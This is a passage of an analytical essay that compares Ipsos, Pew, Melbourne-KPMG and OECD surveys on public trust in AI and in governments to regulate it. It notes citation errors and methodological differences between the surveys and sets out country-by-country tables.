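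A chart in the same chapter has a larger error. It shows 55% for trust in *people* not to discriminate, but Ipsos found 45%. One extra country can't add 10 points to a 31-country average, so this is probably a typing mistake. Anyone relying on the chart would conclude that people trust AI and each other equally.

### Officials, journalists and researchers

White House AI adviser David Sacks cited Stanford's optimism figures at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Shortform's *Inside America's AI Strategy* (2026), a podcast summary from the same week, reports that 83% of Chinese people and 39% of Americans believe AI will do more good than harm, and attributes the numbers to a "Stanford poll". Sacks warned that such pessimism could lead to overregulation and weaken the US in competition with China. The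 numbers are correct but come from Ipsos's spring 2024 survey, and a newer one was available. Ipsos had also asked about the benefits and drawbacks of AI products, and the answers can't be used to judge whether the regulation Americans want would be excessive.

BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor report, makes the same comparison between China and the US. It credits both Ipsos and Stanford but prints the sample size of the 2022 survey, 19,504, beside the title of the 2024 one. Shopifreaks' *A Stanford study found 38% of Americans are excited about AI* (2026) attributes the 31% to Stanford alone. It summarises an article in the magazine Rest of World by Rina Chandran, who argues that low enthusiasm and trust have real downsides, pointing to faster adoption of AI in countries like Singapore. The figure is again correct, but Singapore differs from the US in so many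 ways that the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of trust. Leaving out Ipsos also leaves readers without its warnings about samples and averages.

Ipsos gave the 2025 results exclusively to the Guardian. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) correctly reported that people in Britain, the US, Australia and Canada were more nervous than those in the largest EU economies. It added that the global split between "wonder and worry" appears to correlate with trust in governments to regulate AI. In Ipsos's country results, that trust correlates with excitement but not with nervousness.

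The World Economic Forum used the 2022 survey to argue for more trustworthy AI. Its article *5 charts that show what people around the world think about AI* (Myers, 2022) reports that "just 50%" trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. The article also includes a statement by Kay Firth-Butterfield that people must understand AI to trust it. Understanding and trust are correlated in Ipsos's country results, but this doesn't show that understanding produces trust. The figures in the text are correct, although a photo caption misstates six in ten adults as "one in six".

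Few academic papers seem to analyse Ipsos's country results. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of Germany and China, lists the 2022 survey among its references. Larger comparisons tend to use other data. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has its own measures of trust in government and technology companies, and *Conditional Values* (2026) uses the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project. One likely reason is that researchers usually want each respondent's answers, while Ipsos's reports give national percentages.

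### Pew's results for the same countries

The closest check on the government question is a survey of 25 countries conducted that same spring by the Pew Research Center, an American non-profit pollster. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The closeness of this figure to Ipsos's average of 54% is a coincidence. In the 21 countries that both organisations covered, the average is 56% for Pew and 49% for Ipsos, and many national results are far apart.

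| Country | Ipsos: trust the government | Pew: trust the country | Difference in points | Pew's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 40% | 64% | +24 | Phone |
| India | 65% | 89% | +24 | Face to face |
| Hungary | 33% | 56% | +23 | Phone |
| Germany | 49% | 70% | +21 | Phone |
| Netherlands | 48% | 68% | +20 | Phone |
| Australia | 46% | 65% | +19 | Panel |
| Britain | 39% | 57% | +18 | Phone |
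| United States | 31% | 44% | +13 | Panel |
| Türkiye | 48% | 60% | +12 | Face to face |
| Japan | 32% | 41% | +9 | Phone |
| South Africa | 55% | 64% | +9 | Face to face |
| South Korea | 46% | 55% | +9 | Phone |
| Sweden | 46% | 55% | +9 | Phone |
| France | 42% | 47% | +5 | Phone |
| Spain | 55% | 55% | 0 | Phone |
| Indonesia | 76% | 74% | −2 | Face to face |
| Poland | 61% | 53% | −8 | Phone |
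| Brazil | 48% | 36% | −12 | Face to face |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | −13 | Phone |
| Mexico | 67% | 50% | −17 | Face to face |
| Argentina | 61% | 33% | −28 | Face to face |

The correlation between the two sets of results is only 0.32, and with 21 countries chance could produce about 0.43. Removing Argentina, Brazil and Mexico raises it to 0.59, but that figure depends heavily on India and Indonesia, which score high in both surveys. Removing those two as well lowers it to 0.31. The surveys therefore agree on a few countries at the extremes but hardly at all on how the rest rank.

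Ipsos and Pew both found that American trust is low. In Pew's survey, however, the US ranks 20th of 25 countries, above Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece, which is last at 22%. Stanford's highlight that the US has the lowest trust of any country therefore holds only for Ipsos's question and list of countries.

### Why the surveys differ

Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) asked how much people trusted several "countries and organizations" to regulate AI effectively. The possible answers were a lot, some, not too much, none at all, or not sure. Several features of this question could lead more people to report trust than Ipsos's question does. "Some trust" is an easy answer for someone with mild confidence, and 48% of Germans chose it. People may feel warmer towards their country than towards its government. Pew also asked about China, which a median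 of 27% trusted, and people's own country may seem more trustworthy by comparison.

These features would tend to raise trust everywhere, so they could explain why Pew's average is 6 points higher than Ipsos's. They could not explain why Pew's result is 24 points higher in Canada but 28 points lower in Argentina. The cause of those gaps must have different effects in different countries.

Interviewers are one possible reason for the gap between Pew's and Ipsos's results, since people may give more positive answers to a person than to a screen. Pew's results are on average 10 points higher than Ipsos's in the countries where it phoned people, but 2 points lower where it interviewed them face to face. In the US and Australia, where Pew used panels that mostly answer online, its results are 13 and 19 points higher. Interviewers can't be the main cause if the gap is as large without them.

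The samples probably matter more. In the Ipsos survey, trust averages 59% in the five countries in the table with connected samples (Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye) and 45% in the 15 with samples that Ipsos considers representative. In Pew's nationally representative surveys, the same groups average 57% and 53%, so the gap shrinks from about 14 points to about 4. This suggests that connected samples could inflate trust by more than the roughly 6 points implied by the education gap. But five countries are too few to be confident, and Argentina, which has the biggest discrepancy, isn't one of them.

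The difference between "country" and "government" may explain Hungary's result, since people there could distrust the current government and still have faith in their country's institutions. Politics still affects answers about the country, though. Poushter and colleagues found that, a few months into a Republican presidency, 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI. Pew's report uses the heading "Trust in governments to regulate AI", so its researchers don't seem to consider the distinction important.

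The wording also differs, with Ipsos asking about "responsibly" and Pew about "effectively". A government can mean well but lack the skill or power to control large companies. If many Argentines, Mexicans and Italians see their governments that way, they would answer Ipsos more favourably. The habit of agreeing with survey statements may also contribute, since it affects Ipsos's format more than Pew's. But India, where people agree readily, has one of the largest gaps in the opposite direction. Uncertainty explains only part of the Argentine result. Pew found 23% of Argentines unsure, but even among those who took a side, only 43% trusted their country.

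Nobody has tested these explanations directly. A pollster could do so by randomly splitting one sample in half and asking each half a different one of the two questions. Until then, a difference of 10 or even 20 points between countries on the government question may come from the method, even though it is well outside Ipsos's credibility interval.

India's result in the Pew survey also makes it unclear what people are judging. In India, 89% of respondents trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, including 71% who had a lot of trust, yet only 46% had heard or read anything about AI. Many must have been expressing general confidence in India.

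### Confidence in governments and companies

A third large survey found the reverse of Ipsos's conclusion that people trust governments more than business on AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues led the study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed about 48,000 people online in 47 countries. The full report, KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), shows how much confidence respondents had in different institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest.

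| Confidence in... | Advanced economies: moderate or high | High only | Emerging economies: moderate or high | High only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 58% | 26% | 65% | 39% |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 23% | 75% | 39% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 30% | 84% | 55% |

Technology companies score higher than governments on every measure. Commercial organisations, such as retailers and banks, are closer to what Ipsos asked about, and their ranking against governments depends on whether "moderate" confidence counts. If it does, they score higher than governments in both advanced and emerging economies. If only high confidence counts, governments lead by 3 points in advanced economies and the two tie in emerging ones.

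The study doesn't refute Ipsos's findings, because developing AI and regulating it are different jobs. Someone may doubt that civil servants can build a good AI system and still want them to set the rules. 69% of respondents wanted the government or existing regulators to regulate AI, slightly more than the 65% who wanted the industry to do so. But the results show that the public has no fixed preference for governments over companies on AI in general.

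The Melbourne study's results for individual countries match Ipsos's in some cases and Pew's in others. In Hungary, at least half of respondents lacked confidence in their government, which fits Ipsos's low score and supports the idea that Pew's use of the word "country" raised reported trust there. At least half of respondents in Argentina and Italy also lacked confidence in their governments, which fits Pew's finding of little trust there, whereas Ipsos found much more. All three surveys found low trust in Japan and the US and high trust in India.

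The studies agree better on changes over time. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice, the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% in 2022 to 62% in 2024. Ipsos found the same 13-point increase in nervousness between 2021 and 2023. The share who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, a steeper decline than in Ipsos's trust questions. Bias was among people's smallest concerns in both economic groups. KPMG suggests that people may not know that AI can reproduce biases in its data, which would also help explain why most people in the Ipsos surveys trust AI not to discriminate.

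People in emerging economies also reported more trust in AI in the Melbourne study, and Gillespie and colleagues found that the difference remained after controlling for age and education. This is some evidence that the similar pattern in Ipsos's data is real, although the Melbourne study also missed people who are offline.

### Individuals and countries

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asks a question similar to Ipsos's. In OECD (2026), on average 42% of people thought it likely that their government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. The figure was 60% in Switzerland (Ipsos had found 55%), 55% in Mexico (67%), 54% in Australia (46%), 54% in South Korea (46%) and 30% in Ireland (49%). The OECD counted only answers of 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 as "likely", so answers in the middle didn't add to these percentages.

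The OECD also compared individuals, which Ipsos's published data don't allow. It asked whether people were confident that government use of AI would achieve six outcomes, including lower costs, better services and fair treatment. People who expected government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident of 0.75 more outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people in the same country. This was the strongest link with any opinion about government that the OECD measured. The difference between the youngest and oldest adults was 0.35 outcomes.

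People who trust their institutions tend to be optimistic about government AI, but the pattern is much weaker between countries, and those with high trust aren't necessarily more optimistic than others. Each country has its own starting level of optimism, which may depend on its experience with digital services or its attitudes to technology. Someone in a sceptical country can therefore be more hopeful than their neighbours but less hopeful than the average person elsewhere.

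Pew's data show a similar link among individuals. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports, in its chapter on national trust, that in 19 countries people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 points. This is close to a direct test of Ipsos's theory about nervousness, and the results fit the theory better than Ipsos's own national figures do. It is still unclear which comes first. Trust in regulators may calm people, or people who like AI may see less for regulators to get wrong.

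The Melbourne study found that people who considered current AI rules adequate were much more likely to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67 among individuals. But 83% of respondents weren't aware of any AI law or policy in their country, so most of them can't have been judging the rules themselves. The correlation probably reflects a general confidence in institutions and technology. *Conditional Values* supports this interpretation. Across 24 countries, it found that optimism about science and technology was the most consistent predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity, and that trust in institutions was a less consistent one.
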